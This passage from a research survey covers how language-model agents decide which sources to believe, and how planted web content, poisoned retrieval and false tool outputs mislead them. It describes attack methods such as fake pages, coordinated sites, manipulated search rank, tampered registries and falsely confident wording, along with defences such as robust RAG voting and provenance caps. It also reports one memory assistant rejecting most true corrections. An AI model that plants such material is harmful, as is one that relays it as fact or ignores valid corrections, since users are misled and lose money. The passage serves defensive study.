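Agreement among other speakers also sways models. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In a milder test, with a single misleading contribution from another agent, its accuracy fell by 18 to 29 points. It fell less on facts when the model also knew related facts. For instance, a model that knows a mathematician's career is harder to mislead about one post he held. This may loosely resemble Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry. Because the models always started with correct answers, the test can't show whether wrong beliefs with similar support would also resist a true correction.

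Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the type of source affects which answer a model favours. They gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or company, and asked which value was right. The models had no prior knowledge of these subjects. The researchers first recorded the probability a model gave to each answer with no sources named, then measured how far it shifted when they attributed the tables to different kinds of source.

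The models' preferences were surprisingly similar. They generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They preferred any named source to an unnamed one, and sources with more readers or followers to those with fewer. These defaults are reasonable, but simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference, even though a copy adds no evidence. An agent that does this might believe the regulator over one forum post about a refund, then side with the forum after seeing the same post twice.

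In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly about credibility said it trusted one source more, but it favoured the other when it had to choose between tables. Most models also rarely chose the option of saying the question couldn't be answered, even when no sources were named and they had no basis for choosing. OLMo-2-7B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4%.

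The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are all old by now. The study measures relative preference and doesn't test whether a model was right to believe any source. The models also couldn't look for more evidence, as an agent would.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, include several much newer models. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about something like the location of a parcel, and the model sees how often each has been right in the past. In one test the model says which source has the better record. In another it decides which report to support. The researchers then exchange the two records, leave everything else alone, and see how often the decision changes. They measure the effect as

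P(B | B's source has the better record) − P(B | A's source has the better record)

where A and B are the two rival claims and P is the share of decisions in favour of B. If nothing else favours either claim, a Bayesian forced to choose would always side with the better source, so the effect would be 100 percentage points. The table shows this effect and those of three other changes. A negative figure means that a change moved decisions in the opposite direction from the one the researchers counted as positive.

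| Model | Identifies the better source (%) | Track record | Independence of the reports | Time of the event | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
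| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

All seven models could identify the more reliable source almost perfectly, but they varied widely in whether they acted on this knowledge. When the two sources' records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, while Qwen3.8-27B showed no net switching. Asking an agent which of two websites is more reliable therefore doesn't show a developer whether the agent will act on its answer.

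No model was sensitive to everything it should have been. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence, as an agent must when ten sites copy one press release, but it largely ignored track records. GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to track records but largely ignored independence, possibly because the track record had already settled its choice. The order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's decisions by 43.7 points, though order has no bearing on which claim is true. It had almost no effect on the newest models tested.

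Prompting changed some of these behaviors. For two 27B Qwen models, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points, compared with a structured record of the evidence alone. The models evidently already had the information but needed an instruction to use it.

These decisions have no official right answer, so the study shows which features affect a model's choices but not how accurate the model is. The exception was a test in which the researchers added a trusted record that settled the matter, and each of the seven models in the table chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time. The models readily accept a correction that is labeled as trustworthy, but web pages don't come with dependable labels.

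### Advice from a source that is always wrong

Guo and colleagues tested whether small models adjust to a source's stated accuracy. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and a suggested answer from a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By the Bayesian standard, the suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested option by

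3r / (1 − r)

This is 1 when r is 25%, because such a predictor is no better than chance. It is 57 when r is 95% and about 0.16 when r is 5%.

Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B both moved towards the suggested option when the source's stated accuracy was 25%, as well as when it was zero. They could reject an option that the prompt plainly ruled out, since they moved away from it when the prompt said a professor thought it was not the answer. But they did not treat a suggestion from a source that is always wrong as ruling the option out.

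The stated accuracy had little effect, which tells us more than the direction does. Going from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the effect on the odds by 361, but it did so by only about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. The models hardly distinguished a nearly perfect source from a nearly useless one. This problem goes beyond trusting every source too much, which a developer might correct by discounting them all.

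The researchers also attributed suggestions to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". On average, these still made the model more likely to choose the suggested option, though much less so than suggestions attributed to the user's dog. A shift of the average size would raise an option's probability from 25% to about 34%, compared with at least 71% for the dog. In some of its reasoning, the model treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction. Placing ordinary suggestions inside a mock web page with a warning not to trust it also reduced their effect without removing it.

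Both models are recent but tiny, because the researchers needed hundreds of responses to each question to measure these shifts and couldn't afford that many from large models. The results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that a large model can make full use of a source's record, while those for GPT-5.4 suggest that size alone isn't enough.

### Tools that contradict what the model can see

Agents that work with images can check a tool's report against the picture. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3-VL-30B agent that could call tools to read text in an image or find objects in it. They asked the agent for its best answer just before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%.

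They then found 309 calls in which the agent had been right and the tool was wrong. The agent kept its correct judgement in most of them but abandoned it in 43, or 13.9%. That percentage is approximate because another model decided which tool results were wrong, and two runs of that process disagreed on 35% of the cases.

A more direct contradiction did much more damage. The model saw photographs known to contain a certain object, along with text that looked like a detector's report. When the report correctly listed the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the report falsely stated that nothing had been detected, the average fell to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the average only to 0.461. Ordinary faulty results may do less harm because many of them don't bear directly on the question. These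 tests show excessive trust in tools, but they can't show how the agent would respond if the tool was correct and the agent had misread the image.

### Corrections that agents ignore

Agents do sometimes reject evidence, and when they do, they often hold on to something they inferred or wrote themselves.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured what agents in simulated environments believed before an action, after the action but before seeing its result, and after seeing the result. The agents had no strong opinion at first, but once they had acted, they formed a strong and mistaken belief about what had happened. Seeing the result moved them slightly in the right direction, but not far enough to change their minds. The paper's term for this is belief inertia. A booking agent with this problem would submit a payment, assume it had gone through, and carry on with the itinerary even though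 the next page showed that the card had been declined.

Saved notes can preserve mistakes in the same way. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that has noted that it is in a bathroom and that a metal pot contains an unknown substance. It then observes a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrects the room but keeps the claim about the pot, although the same observation contradicts both. Later the error about the room returns, and the claim about the pot becomes vague and finally drops out of the notes without the agent ever recording that the pot was empty. The example shows that an agent can accept only part of a correction, and that a false note can disappear without the agent learning the truth, but a single case can't show how common the problem is.

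An agent may also understand a correction but fail to apply it. In *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, several models correctly labelled new information as weakening a claim, but on the same turn still answered "yes" when asked whether the claim followed. In the refund example, the agent would agree that complaints from unpaid customers count against the promise and then repeat that the seller pays refunds.

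These studies can detect when an agent refuses to correct a belief, because the agent starts out wrong and the new information is good. Their tasks and models differ from those in the studies of excessive acceptance, so we can't safely compare how common the two failures are. A plausible guess is that agents readily abandon knowledge from training or a judgement about an image when a tool result contradicts it, but are less willing to abandon a conclusion they have already written down or acted on. Testing this would require giving the same agent true and false corrections to both kinds of belief.

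### Answers that leave out the disagreement

When good sources conflict, an agent can avoid both failures by reporting the conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do this. It splits each answer into separate claims and compares each one with every document the model received. A claim is labeled conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A carefully worded claim can avoid this label, because a document counts as supporting it even if it supports only the part that reports the other side's view.

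They tested 100 questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the claims in the answers were conflicted: 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano, both small models released in 2026, and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Instructing the models to give a balanced answer barely helped. The most emphatic instruction lowered the share of conflicted claims by about one percentage point for GPT-5.4-Mini and raised it by about two for Qwen3-32B.

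## False information planted to mislead an agent

Unlike a faulty search tool, which returns the wrong page by accident, an attacker chooses the wrong page on purpose and can write it to suit the agent's task. Schlichtkrull calls misleading an agent with false or biased information, without giving it instructions, an "attack by content". Indirect prompt injection, the better-known attack, places instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent follows them.

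Schlichtkrull describes two ticket sellers whose pages could each get an agent to buy an overpriced ticket. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, which is an instruction and works only if the agent obeys strangers. The other promises a 90% refund, which is a statement. It is an attack only if the promise is a lie, and it works only if the agent believes it.

### Why filters don't catch a false statement

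Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, for example by training a model to recognise commands in a retrieved document. Even if such a defence worked perfectly and the agent never obeyed a web page, a false promise of a refund could still mislead it. The agent would read the promise, work out that the ticket would cost £10 after the refund, and buy it, following only its user's instruction to find the cheapest ticket.

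The wording of a claim seldom helps an agent tell whether it is false. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting lies from wording alone. Language models can also imitate the style of a trustworthy source. But the agent cannot refuse to be persuaded by anything it reads, because then it could never learn from a web page that a rival's ticket is cheaper.

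Some planted pages contain no false sentences. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) studies pages that are true but answer a slightly different question from the one the agent is working on. A seller could publish a page that closely matches what users ask for but describes a product that fails one of their requirements, such as a cheap fare to the right city that doesn't include the checked bag a user wants. Such pages may be harder to filter than ordinary misinformation because a fact-checker would find no errors in them.

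### What an attacker may control

Even an attacker who controls only one ordinary web page can sometimes mislead an agent. In a test reported in February 2026, a BBC journalist spent 20 minutes writing a post on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The post cited a championship that doesn't exist and put its author first. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes the journalist's account that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, although Claude was not fooled. The OECD's incident database entry *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) also records the case. Despite Schneier's title, the false claims seem to have reached the systems through web search, not training.

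According to CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026), the trick worked partly because the topic was niche. Presumably no other page ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, so nothing contradicted the post. The case shows that deployed systems will repeat an unopposed claim from a source with an obvious interest in it. We can't tell from it what they would do if sources disagreed, or whether an agent that could fill in a payment form would have spent money based on such a claim.

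An attacker with several websites can make a claim seem to have independent support. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) simulates an attacker who adds three new pages on three new domains without knowing what the agent will search for. One version of the test has 18 honest pages on the topic, and another has only six.

A third power is control over search ranking. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) lists several ways to get it, including paid placement and compromise of the search system itself. But *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a high rank as fairly good evidence of reliability, because developers have spent more than two decades making search engines resistant to manipulation. This disagreement matters because the *ReliabilityRAG* defence gives more weight to higher-ranked pages.

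The most serious case is when an attacker can edit a site the agent has good reason to trust. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions open platforms such as Wikipedia, and data vendors that collect material from third parties. If someone tampered with the aviation regulator's register, the agent would still treat a confirmation there as 500 times more likely if a refund scheme was genuine than if it was bogus. An attacker would gain a similar advantage by getting a false claim into the agent's own saved notes.

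Researchers usually avoid planting false pages on the public web. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) and *Lazy Grounding* instead add documents to the material that an agent can retrieve. This is the responsible choice, but such tests only measure what happens after an agent finds a planted page. They don't measure how hard it is to get an agent to find one.

Schlichtkrull distinguishes rumours and satire, which can mislead an agent unintentionally, from deliberate disinformation, and uses the term "botbait" for disinformation that targets AI agents in particular. An early example appeared on eBay in 2025, when people posted fake listings for a scarce graphics card. The listings warned human readers not to buy, so that only automated buyers would fall for them. Schlichtkrull expects more botbait, partly because people may feel less guilty about cheating a machine.

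### Sixty planted claims

Schlichtkrull tested how often 19 models would pass a planted claim on to a user. The test had ten cases in each of six areas: charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the cases, and Schlichtkrull edited them for plausibility. In one case, the planted text advertises an investment scheme with steady returns of 8% to 12% a month. Each model saw the user's task and the planted text, and answered yes or no when asked whether to pass the text on.

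In other runs, the model also saw a sentence refuting the claim, a critical assessment of the source, or both. The table shows the share of planted claims that models passed on.

| What the model saw besides the claim | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 98.3% | 88% |
| A fact-check | 3.3% | 76.7% | 39% |
| A warning about the source | 0% | 50.0% | 15% |
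| Both | 0% | 31.7% | 5% |

With no protection, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, relaying none of the ten health claims but all ten of the charity claims. Every model relayed claims about fake charities almost every time, and claims about useless products nearly as often. Larger models were not reliably safer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 relayed 78.3% of the claims, while the 405-billion-parameter version relayed 95.0%.

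The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. In Pollock and Gillies's terms, the fact-check is a rebutting defeater, which leaves the model with two conflicting claims, while the warning is an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason to believe the original claim. The warnings may also have worked better because they used stronger language.

These results show only that models can use good advice when it is given to them. Schlichtkrull wrote every fact-check and warning, so each one was correct and addressed the right claim, and the agent didn't have to look for it. An agent on the web would have to produce its own. Schlichtkrull reports a 2024 figure that leading automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. If a system gave yes-or-no verdicts and was right 65% of the time for both true and false claims, a favourable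 verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. That verdict would raise the probability of the refund from 0.27 to about 0.41, still far below the 0.91 needed when a dishonest seller would keep the £100 and the rival charges £20.

The experiment also included no true documents, so it can't show how often models would wrongly refuse one. Eight models passed along nothing when they saw both the fact-check and the warning, and some of them may reject anything that carries a warning. If so, a dishonest seller could exploit this by publishing a false warning about an honest rival. To test for this behavior, a researcher would have to attach false warnings to true documents and check whether the models still passed the documents along.

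A smaller test examined the effect of general advice, such as the line "do not blindly trust sources" in the instructions xAI published for its Grok chatbot. Grok 3 relayed 91.7% of the claims under a plain prompt, 65.0% with the official instructions, and 70.0% with those instructions minus the sceptical lines. Something else in the instructions must account for most of the improvement, and the five-point difference between the last two figures is three cases out of 60.

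### Fact-checking in five steps

Schlichtkrull's proposed defence is for agents to do what human fact-checkers do. The steps are easiest to follow with the refund promise.

1. **Choose which claims to check.** The agent can't investigate every sentence it reads, so it sets aside claims that matter little or that it can settle cheaply. The refund promise is worth checking because a £100 payment depends on it.
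2. **Look for evidence elsewhere.** The agent searches for complaints from customers, news reports and earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Earlier fact-checks are especially useful because misleading claims tend to be repeated.
3. **Assess the sources.** The agent finds out who runs the seller's site and what others have written about it, and does the same for the sites that supplied its evidence.
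4. **Decide whether to believe the claim.** The agent needs a rule for when the evidence conflicts and another for when it finds none.
5. **Explain the decision.** The agent tells its user which sources it believed and why, so that the user has some chance of noticing if an attacker has misled it.

Steps two and three add searches and model calls, which make the agent slower and more expensive. Journalists who use automated fact-checking often cite cost as a reason not to use it more. Schlichtkrull relies on the first step to keep the cost down, but an attacker can get past that step by keeping each claim too minor to be worth checking.

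The pipeline can also fail because of timing. People give most to disaster charities just after a disaster, when they want an agent to act quickly and there may be no reliable page about a new charity. A seller may also behave honestly until it has enough customers, then defraud them. Evidence about its past would be accurate, but the agent would still lose the money. For such cases, Schlichtkrull suggests that agents also estimate the risk of trusting a source, regardless of the evidence about the claim.

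Evidence may be planted or slanted. An attacker who expects a fact-check can put false material where the fact-checker will look. Human judgements of credibility are also biased. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than claims from female sources. An agent that learned from such ratings could wrongly dismiss honest sources.

### One false article among thousands

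Schlichtkrull's models judged a single text and couldn't search. Shah and Ozgur let agents run unlimited searches of an artificial web, where the researchers knew which articles were true and could control the ranking.

They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with a total of 77 websites and 15,476 articles. Each site had a type (such as news, research or conspiracy), a political slant, and a credibility score between 0 and 1. The generator drew scores between 0.1 and 0.4 for 43% of the sites and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the rest. They left out the middle range because models in a pilot study struggled to tell middling sites from good or bad ones. Agents never saw the scores and had to infer a site's quality from its articles. Less credible sites published about as often as credible ones, so agents couldn't judge a site by how much it published.

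The questions concerned invented laws, companies and studies, so the agents couldn't answer from memory. Shah and Ozgur also removed any question that GPT-5 got right without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587. Each agent answered every question ten times under ordinary conditions and ten times with one false article placed at the top of its first search results. The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

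In one worked example, an agent is asked for the maximum penalty for breaking a fictional law on AI agents in finance. At least four articles on different sites give the true figure of $2.5 million. A planted article gives $8.7 million and cites a study that doesn't exist. It also claims that the lower figure comes from an abandoned draft, which would give a credulous agent a reason to dismiss the other articles. An agent that compares the sources should notice that nothing else in the fictional world supports the higher figure or the study.

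| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models could barely do the task, so the evidence comes from the other four. Those four lost about 65% to 86% of their accuracy, even though every true article was still available to them.

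The models barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question under ordinary conditions and 6.61 with the false article. In one run on the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. More searching wouldn't always have helped, since in some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, so a user couldn't have relied on low confidence to signal a wrong answer.

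People did much better with the same search tool. On a sample of 50 questions from one world, they got 98% right under ordinary conditions and 93% right with the false article. The exact size of this gap isn't reliable, because the same annotator answered each question under both conditions and may have remembered answers, and because 93% of 50 isn't a whole number. The scores still show that the questions were answerable.

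The agents already had instructions to compare several sources and to be sceptical because some articles might be fabricated. As with Grok, this general advice was not enough.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high rank as a sign of truth, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this, since they always put the false article first. The earlier *DRNOISE* results suggest that rank is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy when researchers merely added a misleading document to the collection. They also suggest that the problem isn't limited to the older models in the Synthetic Web study. Like *DRNOISE*, the Synthetic Web study only tests whether agents accept too much.

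### Guarantees against a few bad pages

Fact-checking does not guarantee that a planted page won't change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to prove such a guarantee for written answers. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model is given retrieved documents along with a question. The paper's method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a planted document can't affect the answers drawn from the other documents.

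A vote illustrates the guarantee. Suppose an agent retrieves ten pages about whether the seller pays refunds, and an attacker controls at most two. Of the eight honest pages, five lead to "no", two lead to "yes" and one gives no answer, so "no" is three votes ahead. If both planted pages lead to "yes", "no" still wins five to four. In general, the result can't change if the winning answer's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. This holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

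Written answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword only once per answer. It then asks the model to answer the question from the most common keywords, without the documents. Another version has the model read each document separately and adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one document can add at most 1 to any word's total.

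Xiang and colleagues then worked out, question by question, every answer an attacker could cause. With ten documents, one of them malicious, the small model Mistral-7B was certain to answer correctly on 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. With short written answers and the keyword method, the guarantee covered 38% of questions, although the model got 71% right when nobody attacked it. The other 33% that it got right without an attack might survive one, but aren't guaranteed to. When the researchers planted false information, 72% of answers were still correct, compared with 16% for an ordinary system. The defence made the models between 1.16 and 3.65 times slower.

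All of this assumes that useful honest documents outnumber malicious ones. If half of the ten documents are malicious, the guarantee disappears. Xiang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. But each page gets its own vote, even if several are copies of one press release. Schlichtkrull adds that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together. Reading documents separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them, as those in the Synthetic Web do. The model can read documents in groups, but then one bad document spoils its whole group's answer.

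Shen and colleagues replaced the keyword count with a search for contradictions. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The guarantee holds when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the second model makes few errors, and it becomes stronger as the number of documents grows. If the second model made no errors, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the documents were malicious. It keeps more of the original text than RobustRAG does and produced noticeably better biographies.

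For larger collections, they sample documents and give higher-ranked ones more weight. With 50 documents, the first gets about 175 times the weight of the last. Mistral-7B's accuracy on news questions stayed at 72% when they planted an instruction in the last document, but fell to 54% when they planted it in the first. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. Giving more weight to high ranks makes sense if attackers mostly end up near the bottom, but it helps an attacker who can reach the top, as in the Synthetic Web.

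Tan and colleagues' method turns small groups of documents into points in a mathematical space, where similar texts lie close together, and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. This avoids the heavy computation of asking the model for a separate answer from each document. The method requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of planted text, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the documents to be clean. Ten documents, for example, make 45 pairs. With two planted documents, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, and the condition fails. In one test where a fifth of the documents were planted, the attacker's answer appeared 1% of the time and 71% of answers were correct. The proof shows a limit on how far planted documents can move the system's summary of the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

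These methods act after the search. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also describes defences that act on the search or the ranking of results, and others that trace an error back to its source. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of bad documents at the search stage before relying on a vote.

*GuardRAG* (2026) removes groups of retrieved documents that look coordinated. The paper acknowledges that there may be no pattern to detect if only a few planted documents are retrieved, and that the method may mistake honest documents that agree closely for a coordinated attack and delete them. For example, an agent could lose ten genuine customer reviews because they all describe the same refund.

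Methods that rely on agreement among pages can't do much on subjects that few people write about. *Security of Deep Research Agents* includes a sparser version of its test with three planted pages and six honest ones on the topic, where each search returns four results. The planted pages could therefore take three of the four places, even though most pages on the topic are honest. There were probably no honest pages to contradict the hot-dog ranking.

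## Building acceptance checks and source records into an agent

A plain agent loop has no separate step for accepting a claim, so a developer who wants one has to build it into the software around the model. That software can hold a claim back until it has been checked, store it with a record of its source, and find everything that depends on the claim if the source turns out to be bad. Several designs from 2026 do parts of this. Most of the evidence for them comes from preprints in which a single team or author tests a new system, often on a new benchmark, and nobody else seems to have repeated the results yet.

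### A model that proposes and a program that decides

Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool designed EB-MAS (Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System). Its language model can suggest changes to beliefs but can't make them. A separate program stores the beliefs, assigns each one a strength, and puts every suggested change through propose, verify and commit stages.

Suppose the agent opens the page with the 90% refund. In the propose stage, the model writes down the claim p, the passages that support it, and how much the agent's belief in p should increase. It also lists signs of pressure on the reader, such as urgency, emotional wording or appeals to authority.

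In the verify stage, the program checks the page's identifiers, dates and signatures, and looks the source up in a registry. It then traces each source's information back to its origin, which Li and colleagues call a provenance root. If ten travel sites all took the promise from the seller's press release, the program counts them as one piece of evidence because they share a root. If the records are missing or contradict each other, it marks the source as unknown and asks for verification before making any important lasting change.

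In the commit stage, the program decides what goes into the store. The evidence has to be traceable and its overall quality Q, a number from 0 to 1, has to reach a set minimum. Even then, the belief's strength can't move by more than

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, r is the amount of pressure in the message and η sets the scale. Let η be 1, and suppose the model wants to raise the strength of p from 0.1 to 0.7. For the seller's page, let Q be 0.3, u be 0.2 and r be 0.5. B is then 0.12, and the strength rises only to 0.22. If the regulator confirms the scheme in neutral language, with Q at 0.9 and r at 0, B is 0.72 and the whole increase goes through.

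The program can accept a change, reduce it to the limit, reject it or quarantine it. The agent can't act on a quarantined claim or pass it on until it is verified. These options resemble the revision rules that let an agent believe, doubt or refuse an input, except that here the outcome depends on the source.

The formula seems backwards in how little it lets an unsure agent change its beliefs. An agent that has never heard of this seller might have a u of 0.9, and the regulator's confirmation could then raise the strength by only 0.09. Under Bayes' rule, good evidence can change an unsure agent's belief a lot. The limit also applies to decreases, so an agent that is unsure about a belief will be slow to drop it.

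A limit on each change wouldn't be enough by itself, because a seller could repeat the promise ten times and gain 0.12 each time. The program therefore keeps a history for every claim and compares the total strength with the total evidence, counting ten repetitions from one root as one piece of evidence.

### What the checks caught

Li and colleagues tested EB-MAS with a GPT-4o-mini agent over four rounds of messages. Some attacks used several sources with a shared origin or repeated one source's message. Others came from a trusted source whose statements drifted a little each round, or built up more confidence than the evidence justified. The good updates included well-supported corrections from trusted sources, so the test could detect an agent that rejected every update.

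| Method | Unsafe updates stored (of 240) | Good updates blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 74 | 0 |
| A list of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| A classifier trained on source records | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without the shared-origin and history checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

With no failures in 240 attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The 219 good updates are those the agent had already approved, so the last column leaves out good updates the agent rejected before the program saw them.

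The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that without the shared-origin and history checks, EB-MAS stored exactly as many unsafe updates as the agent alone. All of its benefit in this test therefore depended on those two checks. Li and colleagues removed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They had also matched the attacks and the good updates on the number of visible sources, the apparent support and the declared reliability. That was a fair way to isolate the two checks, but it gave the other parts of the program little chance to help.

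Source records were also unusually good in these tests. In an earlier experiment, a plain list of trusted tools stopped all 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, as did EB-MAS. Li and colleagues say that forged records and corrupted registries still need testing. Websites often copy press releases without credit, and the program can merge sources only if it can discover their common origin.

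### A threshold for corrections

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a simpler rule for an assistant that stores beliefs between conversations. The assistant accepts a user's correction to a stored belief if its confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or if its own document collection supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the old belief and logs the refusal.

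EB-MAS examines the evidence for the new claim, whereas this rule depends mostly on how firmly the assistant holds the old one. Documents can help a user correct a strongly held belief, but Cochinescu concedes that a user can rewrite any weakly held belief without support, even if the documents contradict the user. The assistant also accepts any correction about something it has no stored belief on, which is close to what the AGM vacuity postulate requires.

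The rule can also make a lie harder to overturn than the true belief it replaced, because the assistant stores every accepted correction with a fixed confidence of 0.85. Suppose it believes with a confidence of 0.6 that the seller pays no refunds, and someone working for the seller tells it otherwise. The assistant accepts the lie, which is now above the 0.75 threshold, so an honest user can't correct it without a supporting document.

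On a small constructed benchmark of 60 facts, the assistant accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. It could tell them apart to some extent, but it refused more than half of the true corrections. Counting corrections on subjects where it held no belief, the figures were 87.5% and 42.0%. The assistant used a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a more capable one might do much better.

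A threshold also depends on how confidence is estimated. The assistant used the lower of two estimates: the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and how often it gave the same answer when asked again. In a later analysis, Cochinescu found that the word-probability estimate ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Agreement between repeated answers did so 66% of the time. An assistant that relied on word probabilities alone might protect wrong answers more than correct ones.

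### Confident wording and the reliability of 0.96

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), another single-author preprint, describes Nous, a memory system for agents that stores probabilities where other systems store a list of facts. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as the refund a seller pays, Nous keeps every value it has received, with a probability for each. It also logs how each new report changed those probabilities.

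Nous gives each report a reliability r. It assumes that the source states the true value with probability r, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other values. If there are n possible values, a report therefore multiplies the odds of the value it states, compared with any one of the others, by

r × (n − 1) / (1 − r)

With two possible values and r at 0.9, this is 9. At 0.5 it is 1, and the report changes nothing.

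The update is useful only if r differs between reports. On a standard test of conversational memory, Singh replaced the update with a rule that keeps the last value, and the scores hardly changed. Singh then had a language model estimate r from the wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. In 60 constructed scenarios, this version was right every time in the four kinds where confident speakers tended to be correct. Keeping the last value was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. In the fifth kind, where the speakers who were wrong sounded sure and the one who was right hedged, the version that used wording was never right.

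An attacker will choose that last case. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. With two possible values, each such claim multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by 24. Singh wrote both the attack and the system that scored it, so the result doesn't show that any deployed product has this weakness. But whoever writes a page chooses its wording, so a developer shouldn't let wording raise trust above what the source deserves.

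Singh's remedy is a provenance cap:

r = min(provenance score, content score)

Each channel, such as a user's message or a scraped web page, has a provenance score. Hedged wording can lower a report's reliability below that score, but confident wording can't raise it above it. If web pages have a score of 0.2, the seller's page gets at most 0.2, however confident its wording is.

### Why the flood failed

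Singh tested the cap in a simulation. Four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker then added up to 50 false reports through a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won, with 400 trials per entry.

| How the memory settles conflicts | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
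| Keeps the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates with reliability taken from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates with the provenance cap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nous got the perfect score because it treats the source as a habitual liar, so fifty false reports raise its confidence in the true value. With two possible values, a report with a reliability r of 0.2 multiplies the odds of what it states by 0.25. An untrusted web page is seldom wrong so consistently. Its claims may be very weak evidence, which would mean a factor of about 1. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the report is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, but Nous calculates both from r.

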